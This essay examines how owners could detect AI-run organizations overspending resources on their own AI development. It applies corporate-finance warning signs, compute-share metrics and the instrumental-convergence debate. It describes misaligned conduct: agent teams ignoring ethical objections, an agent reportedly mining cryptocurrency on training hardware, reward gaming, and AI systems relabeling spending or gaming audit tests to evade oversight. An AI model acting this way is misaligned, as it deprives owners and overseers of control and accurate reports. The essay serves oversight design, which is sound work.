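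Anthropic also depends less on investors than OpenAI did in the period its leaked accounts cover. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to the figures in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Anthropic has also signed about $895 billion of purchase and lease commitments, $69.8 billion of which fall due within a year, so this money isn't free cash flow in Jensen's sense. Still, its managers can now pay for a lot of research before they need to ask anyone for more money.

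### Computing that serves two purposes

Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its prospectus, which Tom's Hardware quotes. The same chips can process customers' questions in the afternoon and run experiments at night. Any figure for the share of computing that goes into building the next models therefore depends on records of what the chips were doing and on rules for classifying that work.

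Customers want more computing than Anthropic can supply, so using computing for research also means losing sales. A company whose chips sit idle at night could use them for research then without losing any. In the first half of 2026, each dollar Anthropic spent on computing for customers brought in an average of about $6.80 in revenue. The next dollar would probably have brought in less, since the keenest customers presumably already had access, but owners can use the average to estimate roughly how much revenue they give up when more computing goes to research.

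Internal use of computing is becoming harder to classify as AI does more of the work. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The computing belongs in the self-development share when Claude writes code to train the next model, but not when it fixes the billing system. Both tasks are *inference*, or running a finished model, so an auditor who counted only the computing used for training would miss the self-development done through inference.

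Work for customers can also help build the next model. Suppose the freight company's planning systems use 700 server-hours a day to plan deliveries, then learn from which plans worked. The company needed those hours anyway, so it seems wrong to count them as self-development. But if the systems start planning each delivery five ways to collect more data, the four extra plans are research, even though the company logs them as customer service. An AI developer that trains on conversations with its users has the same problem. Free access is the hardest part to classify because it brings in data but no revenue.

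The total may leave out some computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, and these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says it is debatable whether computing for such sales belongs to the AI developer, which may be unable to move it to research. If the cloud companies had used another $1 billion of computing that Anthropic's accounts left out, including it would lower the share from 66% to 60%.

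### Dollars and machines

Research's share of a developer's computing bill can differ greatly from its share of the machines. Suppose a developer uses 60 units of compute for research and 40 for customers. It booked 80 units years ago at $1 each and rented the other 20 at short notice for $3 each, so its bill is $140.

| How the accountants assign the expensive units | Research computing | Research share of spending |
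|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays the average price | $84 | 60% |
| Customers' work pays for them | $60 | 43% |
| Research pays for them | $100 | 71% |

Each method is reasonable, because the developer may have rented the extra units to meet a surge in customer demand or to avoid delaying a training run. The choice of method matters for Anthropic because compute bought at short notice made up about half of its third-quarter compute bill, and it expects to use more of it in the near term.

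A dollar spent on experiments often buys less calculation than a dollar spent on final training. Epoch AI points out that chips often sit partly idle during experiments, while researchers wait between runs or fix failed ones, but developers keep them busy during a model's final training. Suppose a developer splits its research budget equally between one final training run that uses 40% of the chips' theoretical capacity and many experiments that use 20%. The experiments take half the money but do only a third of the calculations. Epoch AI also found that the three companies it examined spent most of their research computing budgets on experiments and other research, and only a small part on the final training of the models they released.

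### What Chan and colleagues would measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI is taking over AI research. Three of them would also help detect self-serving organizations, though that isn't the paper's aim.

| Metric | What it records | What a rise might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of compute | How much compute each research activity uses | More internal use of finished models suggests more automation |
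| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of all AI research spending | Computing may be replacing researchers |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as dividing compute between teams | People may need to supervise the AI more closely |

Chan and colleagues think companies can track the distribution of compute and the capital share fairly easily, though someone still has to build systems to classify how a company uses its compute. Classifying it may be hard when one model's work can count as research, administration or customer service.

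OpenAI's leaked accounts allow a rough calculation of its capital share. If all $10.59 billion of research spending that went to Microsoft in 2025 was for computing, compute made up at least 55% of the $19.18 billion research budget. But the capital share can rise without automation. If a developer spends $60 million on research computing and $40 million on researchers, its capital share is 60%. A 50% rise in the price of compute would increase that to 69%, even if every researcher kept doing the same work.

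AI involvement in decisions is the most relevant metric for AI-run organizations, and the hardest to collect. Chan and colleagues propose asking the researchers involved in each major decision whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis or made recommendations that people adopted with little change, and what human oversight there was. They rate the feasibility as low to moderate, partly because companies would first have to define which decisions count. Researchers may also understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

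They suggest building the survey into existing approvals, such as the sign-off for a training run, which would reduce the reliance on memory. This wouldn't cover a system that moves computing between teams every few minutes without anyone's approval. Their proposed list of what AI systems may do without human approval would be more useful in that case.

Companies are unlikely to publish much of this. Chan and colleagues consider information about AI's role in major decisions highly sensitive because it can reveal a company's strategy. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for all three metrics, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect trade secrets, but they would obscure a change at any one company. If ten equally large developers each have a self-development share of 60% and one moves to 80%, the industry average rises only to 62%,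 so a regulator looking for drift would need each company's figures.

### How much research Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate its own contribution, so a sample of ratings by outside researchers would make the index more convincing.

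The amended prospectus also warns that Anthropic may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo. Meeting it would be a reason to watch the research more closely, but neither the warning nor the index shows who decides how much computing the research gets. Claude could lead nearly every project while people set a fixed budget, or lead none and still write the recommendation that executives follow when they divide up the chips.

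The two can become connected through many small requests. Suppose people at the freight company approve nine out of ten experiments the planning systems propose. If the systems propose 20 experiments a week this year and 100 a week next year, the number approved rises from 18 to 90. People will have approved each experiment without anyone deciding that research should use five times as much computing.

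### When the share becomes a sign of drift

Suppose the freight company's owners allow its AI systems to use up to 300 server-hours a day to improve themselves. Deliveries take another 700, so the self-development share is 30%. A year later it is 38%, which could have happened in at least two ways:

- Customers left, and deliveries now take 490 hours. Self-development still takes 300, and 300 ÷ 790 = 38%.
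- Deliveries still take 700 hours, but the systems now use 430 to improve themselves, and 430 ÷ 1,130 = 38%.

The systems followed their instructions in only one of the two cases, but the share is the same in both, so the owners also need to see the hours.

A constant share can also hide a breach. If the systems needlessly plan every delivery twice, deliveries take 1,400 hours. The systems can then use 600 hours for themselves, twice the limit, and still report a share of 30%.

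The owners also need to know who set the limit. If they raised it to 430 hours because the systems forecast large fuel savings, the systems would largely have set their own limit. Raising it might be a good decision, but someone other than the systems should check the forecast first.

This requires a dated record of each instruction and who approved it, and a measurement of computing that the AI systems can't alter. The company that rents out the servers can confirm the total hours, but it may not know what they were used for. Someone independent of the AI systems would have to check a sample of jobs to see whether the work labeled as deliveries was for customers.

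Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides to divide its computing between training, research and customers, according to Tom's Hardware. Outsiders therefore can't compare the 66% with any limit its directors may have set, or tell whether Claude had any part in choosing that share. A rise to 80% next year under a plan the directors had approved would not be evidence of drift, though investors might think it unwise. But if the directors had set a limit of 60% and nobody could explain who had authorized more, the current 66% would already be a serious warning.

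## Do the warning signs depend on human motives?

If a company's directors cap the share of computing that goes into new models, they can detect a breach without knowing why it happened. Many of corporate finance's older warning signs are less direct. For example, investors worry about a manager with surplus cash because human managers often gain from running a larger company. An AI system may gain nothing from running a larger company, so the same surplus might be harmless under its control.

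### What managers gain from size

In 1959 the economist William Baumol proposed that managers of large companies try to maximize sales, as long as profits are high enough to satisfy shareholders. Suppose a trucking company can earn $10 million on sales of $100 million, or $7 million on sales of $130 million. If shareholders will accept any profit above $6 million, Baumol's manager chooses the higher sales. In 1964 Robin Marris proposed that managers pursue growth itself. In his theory, managers limit growth mainly because they fear that a low share price will attract a takeover.

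Lucian Bebchuk and Yaniv Grinstein later found that chief executives who had enlarged their companies went on to earn more, even after accounting for share performance. Good share returns raised later pay only to the extent that the company kept the money instead of distributing it as dividends. A larger company may be harder to run, which could justify some of the extra pay, but a manager who notices the pattern still has a reason to expand.

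Job security is another motive. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1989 that managers favor investments that make them hard to replace. Suppose one warehouse system would be worth $12 million whoever ran the company. Another would be worth $11 million under the present manager, who understands it, but only $6 million under anyone else. If he chooses the second, the owners lose $1 million now and would lose another $5 million by replacing him. They would then keep him even if a rival could add $4 million elsewhere in the company.

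Some managers expand their companies because they are too optimistic. Richard Roll suggested in 1986 that many buyers pay too much for other companies because they overestimate what they can do with them. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate looked for chief executives who kept their personal share options long after it would have been prudent to cash them in, since these executives were probably too confident about their companies' future. They made more acquisitions, and their companies' investment followed cash flow more closely. They may have believed they were serving the shareholders, so giving them more shares wouldn't necessarily have helped.

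But managers don't always want growth. In a 2003 paper, *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied American state laws that made hostile takeovers harder. They compared factories owned by companies the laws protected with those owned by other companies. The protected companies raised wages and closed fewer old factories, but they also opened fewer new ones. Their productivity and profits fell, while their size stayed about the same. If their managers had mainly wanted growth, we would expect them to have expanded once they were protected, but they seem to have preferred to avoid difficult decisions.

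### An agent with no salary

The freight company's planning systems receive no pay, hold no rank and have no career to protect, so the findings on pay and prestige give no direct reason to expect these systems to overinvest. This is a serious objection to applying the older warning signs to AI-run organizations, because much of the evidence for those signs is about people who stood to gain from growth.

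Some of the other findings apply more easily to AI systems. A forecasting system can be too optimistic without wanting anything. Shleifer and Vishny's warehouse example also works if the systems choose the $11 million option because of a bad forecast, because replacing them would still be expensive for the owners, whether or not the systems have any interest in staying.

An AI system may also lack the reasons people have for not expanding. Opening a depot means months of negotiations and staff problems for a human manager, who might decide that a modest extra profit isn't worth the trouble. A planning system that can prepare a hundred expansion proposals overnight has no obvious reason to stop at one. So removing human motives could lead to more expansion or less.

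### Growth as a target or a habit

The simplest way for an AI-run company to overexpand is for someone to tell it to grow. If the freight company's owners ask for as many deliveries as possible, the systems may carry out that request by buying trucks that never earn back their cost, which may not be what the owners wanted.

A growth target can also enter through training. Suppose a developer trains a model to run simulated businesses and scores each business by its revenue after five years. Spending $4 million on trucks that bring in revenue worth $3 million today, after running costs, would raise the score but lose the business $1 million. A model that learned to make such purchases in the simulation might also make them at a real company whose owners asked only for profit.

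Training has gone wrong in similar ways on a small scale. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a system that was supposed to stack a red toy brick on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red brick. It learned to stand the red brick on its end instead. Another system, which had to collect keys to open chests, came to treat the keys as a goal in themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. This behavior resembles that of a company that accumulates computing power and neglects its deliveries.

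Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will become much more serious in capable systems, because the examples come from very simple systems. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model recognized an outrageous misreading of its instructions, but it is weaker evidence of whether a model with a budget would buy slightly too much compute, a mistake that might not look wrong even to the people who check it.

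Punishing the behavior during training may not remove it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that gaining power often leads to useful results, which trainers reward. Negative feedback could then teach a system to gain power in ways the trainers don't notice. The freight company's systems, for example, might stop requesting servers for research and request them for deliveries instead.

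Language models have also learned from human writing about business, in which growth usually counts as success. A model acting as chief executive might therefore recommend expansion because executives in its training data usually did, reproducing the results of human motives without having those motives. This is plausible, but the training data also includes shareholders' complaints about waste and textbooks on net present value, and it isn't clear which would influence the model more.

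### Resources as a means to almost any goal

A more general argument applies even if nobody rewards growth. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some things are useful for almost any final goal. Money and computing power will probably help whether an AI system's goal is to cure a disease or calculate the digits of pi. This idea, *instrumental convergence*, suggests that systems with very different goals would all try to acquire resources.

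Alexander Turner and colleagues gave part of the argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define the power of a situation by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

Power(s) = [(1 − γ) ÷ γ] × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present situation, and R(s) is its reward for being there. V*(s) is the total reward it can expect from s onward if it always makes the best choice for its goal. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on later rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the rewards the agent can still influence.

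Options matter because the agent can choose the best one. If we ignore timing and assume that each possible outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to the agent, a single available outcome is worth 0.5 on average. The better of two is worth 0.67, and the best of three is worth 0.75. The freight company's power is therefore 0.75 while its money can still buy trucks, a warehouse or compute, and it falls to 0.5 once the systems have spent the money on trucks.

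Turner and colleagues then shuffle the rewards among the outcomes. Under most of the shuffles, a situation gives at least as much power as another if it offers all the same options, or equivalent ones, plus some more. With some further conditions, moving toward the larger set of options also tends to be the best choice. Once a system is shut down, its only option is to stay shut down, so most possible goals favor avoiding shutdown.

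This result is about keeping options open. Thorstad notes that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that it extends to accumulating resources. Turner and colleagues also show that a move that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be the best one. In one of their examples, a move that leads to a situation with a power of 2/3 is more likely to be best than a move that leads to one with a power of 3/4.

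The argument also fits saving better than growth. An agent that wants to keep its options open should hesitate to pay the $10 million to the owners, but it should also hesitate to spend it on servers. An owner who took the theory literally would expect a large bank balance before an oversized computing budget.

### Gallow's objection and the replies

The philosopher Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, a system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible should go straight to the shop, since acquiring more resources first would only delay the milk.

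Gallow imagines a highly intelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about, and treats those desires as random, so the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. Under his assumptions, the agent tends to favor choices that leave less to chance and those that allow more choices later, and in many decisions it tends to keep its present desires. But he finds no general bias toward acquiring resources or self-improvement.

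One reply is that comparing plans two at a time can miss a strong tendency in how they begin. Suppose the freight company has ten possible plans, nine of which start by saving money. If the systems' goals are random, each plan is equally likely to be best, but there is a nine in ten chance that the best plan starts with saving. Gallow accepts this kind of reasoning and uses it to find the bias toward having more choices later. The disagreement is about whether gaining resources opens up enough choices to outweigh its drawbacks.

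The warning signs often might not depend on human motives. Gallow points out that a bias toward plans that lead to more choices can favor dangerous ones. An agent offered repeated rounds of Russian roulette may keep playing because each round it survives brings another decision. A company that borrows heavily to expand is in a similar position, since it will have many more choices if the expansion works and none if it goes bankrupt.

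Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a weaker version of instrumental convergence. He finds that power is somewhat useful for most goals, but that we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know its goals. The freight company can do everything with $10 million that it could do with $6 million, so the larger sum gives it more power. But $6 million of trucks and $6 million of compute are useful for different things, and which gives it more power depends on its goals. Tarsney thinks the theory predicts more about agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, which the freight company doesn't have.

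Thorstad is more skeptical of the option-counting itself. He imagines adding a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most of the shuffled goals favor going there. It would be more natural to say that an agent might regard all the sheep-counting as one option, but then we can't assume that shutdown is unattractive just because the model represents it as a single state.

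He also doubts that we can learn much about a particular system from random goals. A planning system gets its goals from its developer and its instructions, and it acts on those goals no matter how many shuffled versions of them would favor something else. I think this is the most damaging criticism of using the theorem to predict what companies will do.

It matters less when the instructions are vague and the training is poorly understood, because the developer knows less about what the goals are.

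Other philosophers disagree about how much of the original idea is right. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still think it suggests that AI systems will seek power and self-preservation. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the claim that AI systems would try to preserve their goals, which Gallow had partly accepted. This dispute is relevant to job security because a system that wanted to keep its goals would have a reason to make itself hard to retrain or replace.

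Most of this debate is about whether AI systems would disempower humanity. Thorstad compares that to robbing a bank, and observes that most people who want money also care about other things, so they don't rob banks. The freight company's owners have a smaller worry. They lose $1 million if the systems value extra computing just enough to buy $6 million of it at a bad price. Even if Gallow and Thorstad are right about catastrophe, ordinary overinvestment is still possible.

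### Growth through competition

A whole industry can shift toward self-investment even if no system in it is trying to grow. Suppose two hauliers start out the same size. One earns 10% a year on its capital and pays out four-fifths of that, so it grows by 2% a year. The other earns only 5% but reinvests everything, so it grows by 5%. After 30 years, the second is about 2.4 times as large as the first and owns most of the industry's trucks and computers, even though each dollar it reinvested was worth only about 63 cents if the cost of capital is 8%.

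In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at choosing investments and suppliers. Companies that insist on close human oversight would then lose business to companies that don't, so owners would hand over control even if they disliked it. The economy now serves people partly because it depends on them as workers and customers. If AI systems did most of the work and made most of the spending decisions, that dependence would weaken. In the extreme case, almost all economic activity could go into things like computing infrastructure for purposes that don't matter to people.

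Several things could prevent this. The owners of the first haulier received large payouts, which they could use to start other companies. Competition on price would also limit the badly run haulier's growth, as Jensen argued about most industries. And as long as people own the companies, they can demand dividends. Kulveit and colleagues think such controls may fail together, because companies can use their wealth to influence the governments that regulate them. They describe a possible mechanism without measuring how strong it is. But their argument does show why checking each AI system for ambition wouldn't be enough. (A company that expects a rescue can likewise overexpand without an ambitious manager.)

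### What AI systems have done in business trials

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested teams of AI agents in 12 business scenarios. They define an "AI organization" as several AI agents with different roles that communicate and work toward a common goal. In ten scenarios, the agents acted as a consulting firm and wrote a proposal for a client, such as a bank that wanted higher profits. In the other two, the agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients should receive treatment for sepsis.

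In each scenario, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. For example, the news software could attract more views by recommending false stories. The researchers ran each consulting scenario 15 times and each software scenario 50 times. They compared the teams with a single AI agent using the same model. Another model graded the consulting proposals, and the software tasks had measurable results.

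With Claude Opus 4.1, the consulting teams scored 0.55 points higher than single agents on business value, measured from 0 to 1. They scored 0.48 points lower on how well they followed the ethical principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Single agents refused more often, but refusals explained only about 22% of the gap in ethics scores. People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them, and they found the teams' proposals less ethical, by 0.38 to 0.72.

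The result varied between models and tasks. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethical gap in consulting shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05, but the gap in news recommendations stayed at about 0.14. The researchers found no consistent gap in the two OpenAI models they tested. All five models date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

The transcripts suggest how the teams went wrong. A managing agent divided the work, and agents with narrow tasks lost sight of limits that their tasks didn't mention. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but others ignored these agents and then stopped writing to them. Similar failures could lead to overspending. Suppose the freight company's owners cap self-improvement at 300 server-hours a day, and a managing system divides the work among five others without passing on the cap. If each uses 80 hours, which looks reasonable on its own, the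 company uses 400, even though none of the systems meant to break the limit.

However, these teams pursued the client's business goal too single-mindedly rather than serving themselves. They also had no money of their own to spend on growth.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, using real money and with help from Andon Labs. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, and it was told to make a profit. Instead, it lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to people who asked, and did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. A manager trying to build an empire would have taken the $100. The trial shows poor business judgment, but it can't show what the model would have done with a surplus because the shop never had one.

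*AI caught cheating on tests and mining crypto*, by the campaign group PauseAI, describes an Alibaba-linked AI agent that used training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. A reader's comment below it offers an innocent explanation, that the agent was running sample malware as part of a security audit it had been asked to do.

None of these cases tested whether an AI-run organization with surplus cash would spend too much of it on itself. To test that, researchers would have to let the systems choose between paying the owners and buying more computing for themselves, and know which purchases were worthwhile. They would also have to vary the instructions, because expanding only when asked for growth is a different problem from expanding when asked for profit.

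### Which signs still mean the same thing

Some warning signs record what an organization did with its money. Others record conditions in which human managers have tended to waste it.

| Sign | What it records | What changes when AI systems decide |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases that earn less than the cost of capital | Results of spending | Nothing, if someone independent measures the results |
| Self-development share above an approved limit | Use of computing | Nothing, if the systems can't alter the records |
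| Investment above Richardson's prediction | Difference from usual spending | The usual spending comes from companies run by people |
| Surplus cash | Ability to spend without asking | There is little evidence on how AI systems use it |
| Many takeover defenses | How hard managers are to remove | The systems may not care about being removed |
| Low share ownership by the decision-maker | Who bears the cost of waste | It is always zero, so it can't separate good systems from bad |
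| Pay that rises with size | A reward for growth | Training rewards and instructions take its place |

The first two signs don't depend on motives. If the freight company spends $6 million on compute worth $5 million, the owners have lost $1 million whether the cause was ambition, a bad forecast or a badly written instruction. The cause matters when they decide how to prevent another loss, because a bonus tied to profit might restrain a human manager but wouldn't restrain a system that can't spend the money.

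Surplus cash is a warning sign that depends only partly on human motives. It lets any agent spend without asking investors, whether the agent is an oil executive or a planning system. But the prediction that the agent will waste the money comes from human cases, such as the lawsuit winners who spent their awards on unfamiliar businesses. There is no comparable record yet for AI-run companies. Their owners can reasonably watch spending closely when the cash balance is large, but the balance is much weaker evidence that the spending will be bad.

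## Which tests would work on an AI-run organization

The owners of an AI-run company can learn little from a large cash balance alone, so they could combine several tests. Each of the ten cases supplies one. The tests differ in the records they require and in how easily an organization that knew about them could pass while still expanding.

### Ten tests compared

| Case | What the test measures | Data needed | Needs a share price? | Assumes human motives? | How it fails | How to pass and still expand |
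|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil companies | Cash left after worthwhile projects | Accounts; project forecasts | No | Partly: the evidence of waste is about people | High prices bring cash and good projects together | Forecast that every project will pay |
| Richardson's study | Investment above the usual level | Accounts of many similar companies | Yes, in the original version | No, but people set the usual level | New opportunities count as waste | Raise spending slowly, so that the prediction rises too |
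| Fast growers | Growth in total assets | Balance sheets | Only to measure later returns | No | Unsold goods count as growth | Rent computing |
| Acquisitions | Change in the buyer's value on the news | Daily share prices | Yes | Partly | The price also reflects news about the buyer | Build or rent instead of buying companies |
| Lawsuit winners | Use of unexpected money | Records of the award and later spending | No | Partly | Good projects may have been waiting | Be careful with windfalls, but not with regular income |
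| Berkshire Hathaway | Value created per retained dollar | Retained earnings; a valuation | Yes, or an independent valuer | No | A good business hides bad projects | Record computing as a running cost |
| Endowments | Savings above the usual level | Accounts of similar organizations | No | Partly | Permanent needs look like hoarding | Spend the money before it accumulates |
| State companies | Repeated rescues | Past funding requests and forecasts | No | No | Public service can justify losses | Make stopping more expensive than continuing |
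| OpenAI | Past research spending, counted as an asset | Yearly research costs; a depreciation rate | No | No | It measures cost, not worth | Label research as customer service |
| Anthropic | Share of computing that improves the company's own AI | Job records; an approved limit | No | No | The share moves when customers come or go | Do needless work for customers |

The last column is especially important when AI systems make the decisions. Language models' training data probably includes many of the papers that describe these tests. A system that learns from its scores could also come to favor whatever spending a test leaves out, without intending to deceive anyone.

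In most of the cases, someone could spend money without asking for it, the people with a claim to that money had little power to object, and outsiders couldn't see how good the opportunities were. The oil companies and the universities fit this description well. OpenAI and the loss-making state companies had no surplus of their own, but investors or a government supplied the money.

Oil companies and lawsuit winners spent the money, while charities mostly left it invested, so a limit on spending would not have stopped the charities from hoarding. The causes also differed, from managers' greed to the expectation of a rescue.

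It is unclear whether AI systems have anything like greed. In the experiments in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), AI agents with limited resources needed energy to keep operating. Without explicit economic instructions, they did productive work, exchanged resources and negotiated over opportunities. But they had to acquire some energy, so their behavior doesn't show that they would accumulate more than they needed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that capability alone doesn't show that a system will tend to accumulate resources.

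An AI-run organization may put its resources into its own growth without having a motive to do so. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that compete for resources and copy themselves. Some use part of their resources to help people, while others put everything into their own replication. The second kind spreads unless people direct enough support to the first. This is a theoretical result about populations of AI systems, so an owner can't use it to judge whether a particular company is overspending on growth.

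### One company put through the tests

Suppose an AI-run company stores and ships goods for online shops. It starts the year with $120 million in assets and generates $40 million in cash after running costs.

| Use of the cash | $ million |
|---|---|
| Maintenance | 10 |
| New investment for customers | 9 |
| New investment in its own AI systems | 15 |
| Payout to owners | 2 |
| Added to the bank balance | 4 |

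Richardson's equation predicts $12 million of new investment, and the company made $24 million.

- Free cash flow: 40 − 10 − 12 = $18 million
- Overinvestment: 24 − 12 = $12 million

The overinvestment equals two-thirds of free cash flow, compared with an average of about 20% in Richardson's study. The owners received only $2 million of the $18 million. If the accounts record all the new investment as assets, total assets grew by 23%, which is fast but far below the 125% typical of the fastest growers. Of the new investment, 62.5% went to the company's own AI systems. The bank balance rose by only $4 million, so a test for cash hoarding would show little.

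These figures justify a closer look, but they don't show that the company wasted anything. Suppose an independent valuer estimates that the customer projects are worth $11 million and the AI investment $12 million. Including cash in the bank, the $28 million the company retained is now worth $27 million, or 96 cents per retained dollar, which narrowly fails Buffett's test. Valuing the two investments separately is more useful because it shows that the customer projects created $1.22 of value per dollar and the AI investment only 80 cents.

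The AI investment therefore lost $3 million, a quarter of the measured overinvestment. Free cash flow by Jensen's definition was $21 million, because only the $9 million of customer projects was worth funding.

### Changing one fact at a time

| What changes | Measured free cash flow | Measured overinvestment | Net present value of the AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $18 million | $12 million | −$3 million |
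| The owners ordered the AI spending | $18 million | $12 million | −$3 million |
| Demand doubled | $18 million | $12 million | +$9 million |
| The company expensed the AI spending | $3 million | None | −$3 million |
| All comparable companies are AI-run | $6 million | None | −$3 million |

A bad purchase is still bad if the owners ordered it, but in that case the AI systems were following instructions. The figures are the same either way, so only a record of the order can show that the systems were following instructions.

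Suppose instead that customers sign contracts in March that will double the number of parcels starting next year. The savings from better planning double too, so the AI investment is worth $24 million. Richardson's equation uses the previous year's information, so it still shows $12 million of overinvestment. The owners can find the explanation for this in the contracts, though they might ask why the company didn't spend more on warehouses.

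If the company expenses the AI spending, its reported cash flow falls to $25 million and its recorded new investment to $9 million, which is $3 million below the prediction. Richardson's method corrects for this by adding research spending back, but only if the company records the AI spending as research and not, for example, as hosting for customers.

In the last case, every comparable company is AI-run and invests the same way. The prediction rises to $24 million, so the test no longer shows overinvestment, even though the company still loses $3 million. The owners could base the prediction on the years before AI systems took over, but computing may have become a better investment since then, and they would then mistake any sensible increase in computing spending for waste.

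### Separate accounts for self-development

The owners first need a separate account of what the company spends on its own AI systems. Chan and colleagues suggest that one program could label the jobs on a computing cluster and another the logs of AI agents. They warn that companies may classify the same work differently. That matters less to owners following one company over time than to a regulator comparing several.

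A company's own figures are also hard to verify. Chan and colleagues note that a developer might understate how much of its research AI does, for fear of government intervention, and suggest that outside organizations collect the data. This might cost the warehouse company a few hundred thousand dollars a year. The systems may also turn down good improvements to their own software in favor of worse projects that count as customer work, which would be harder to notice.

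The think tank IFP recommends that AI developers publish how they divide their computing between tasks, including how much goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to experiments designed by people. That comparison would be useful to owners because it gives some idea of who chose the work. IFP thinks the public interest in company-level information outweighs its commercial sensitivity, but it doesn't want the law to require this disclosure. If disclosure is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide will probably reveal the least, though owners can demand the figures privately.

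### A default payout, with more money on request

The warehouse company could keep $20 million a year for maintenance and ordinary investment, and pay the other $20 million to its owners before it spends anything else. Its systems would then have to ask for the $15 million they plan to spend on themselves.

Suppose a good request gains $9 million and a bad one loses $3 million. A review costs $0.5 million and is right four times in five.

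| Average yearly result | Half of requests are good | A quarter are good |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | +$3.0 million | $0 |
| Review each request | +$2.8 million | +$0.85 million |
| Refuse everything | $0 | $0 |

When half the requests are good, reviews cost more than they save, mainly because rejecting one in five good requests gives up an average of $0.9 million a year. With these figures, reviewing is the best policy if between about 14% and 45% of requests are good. Below that range the owners should refuse every request, and above it they should let the systems spend without review. They won't know the percentage at first, so they may have to pay for reviews until they have enough of a record to estimate it.

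Another drawback is the time spent waiting for approval. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes a figure from Anthropic that Claude's working sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people. Without that waiting, the same work would take about a fifth of the time. A company that requires approvals could fall behind rivals that don't, even if its owners make better decisions.

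The number of requests matters too. Pistillo and colleagues warn that large volumes of AI-generated work force reviewers either to approve it without proper checks or to hand the reviewing to more AI. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. The owners should therefore accept only a few large requests a year. Each should state the full cost of the project, so that the owners aren't asked for the rest once stopping has become expensive.

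### Independent valuation

Someone other than the AI systems has to estimate what the $15 million will earn, and later what it did earn. Small shareholders are unlikely to arrange this themselves, because a shareholder with 1% of the company would gain only $30,000 from a $0.5 million valuation that prevented a $3 million loss. Lo and Zhao describe the same problem on a larger scale. In their model, rewarding helpful AI systems burdens the people who do it, while everyone can share the benefit, so the practice may die out. The company should therefore pay for the valuation, but its owners should choose the valuer.

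Valuers may be too cautious about research, because its benefits are uncertain and often arrive late. Suppose an improvement to the planning systems costs $15 million and is worth $18 million. If a valuer underestimates it by a quarter, at $13.5 million, the owners will turn down a $3 million gain. They will never discover the mistake, because nobody can measure the return on a project that didn't happen.

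The owners could estimate how often this happens by funding a random one in ten of the smaller rejected requests. They would lose money on the bad ones but learn whether the valuer is too strict.

An AI valuer would be cheaper than a human one and could examine many more purchases. But if it runs on the same model as the company's planning systems, it may make the same errors. The owners could test it on past projects with known results and compare its estimates with a human valuer's.

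### Limits set by principals

A fixed limit needs less judgment each year. Suppose the owners let the company spend up to $6 million a year on its own AI systems instead of $15 million, and that gains and losses shrink in proportion. The limit saves $1.8 million in a bad year but costs $5.4 million in forgone gains in a good one, so it pays off financially only if fewer than one year in four is good.

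Owners may still want a spending limit for other reasons, such as keeping the systems replaceable. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI agents with control over research could use computing power to improve their hacking skills so they can get around a company's safeguards. This is a prediction, since people still make the major decisions at AI developers. A spending limit would give only partial protection, because a harmful project could cost very little. The owners would also need a list of what the systems may do without approval. Chan and colleagues caution that such lists may not match practice, since people can easily grant exceptions or approve requests without much thought.

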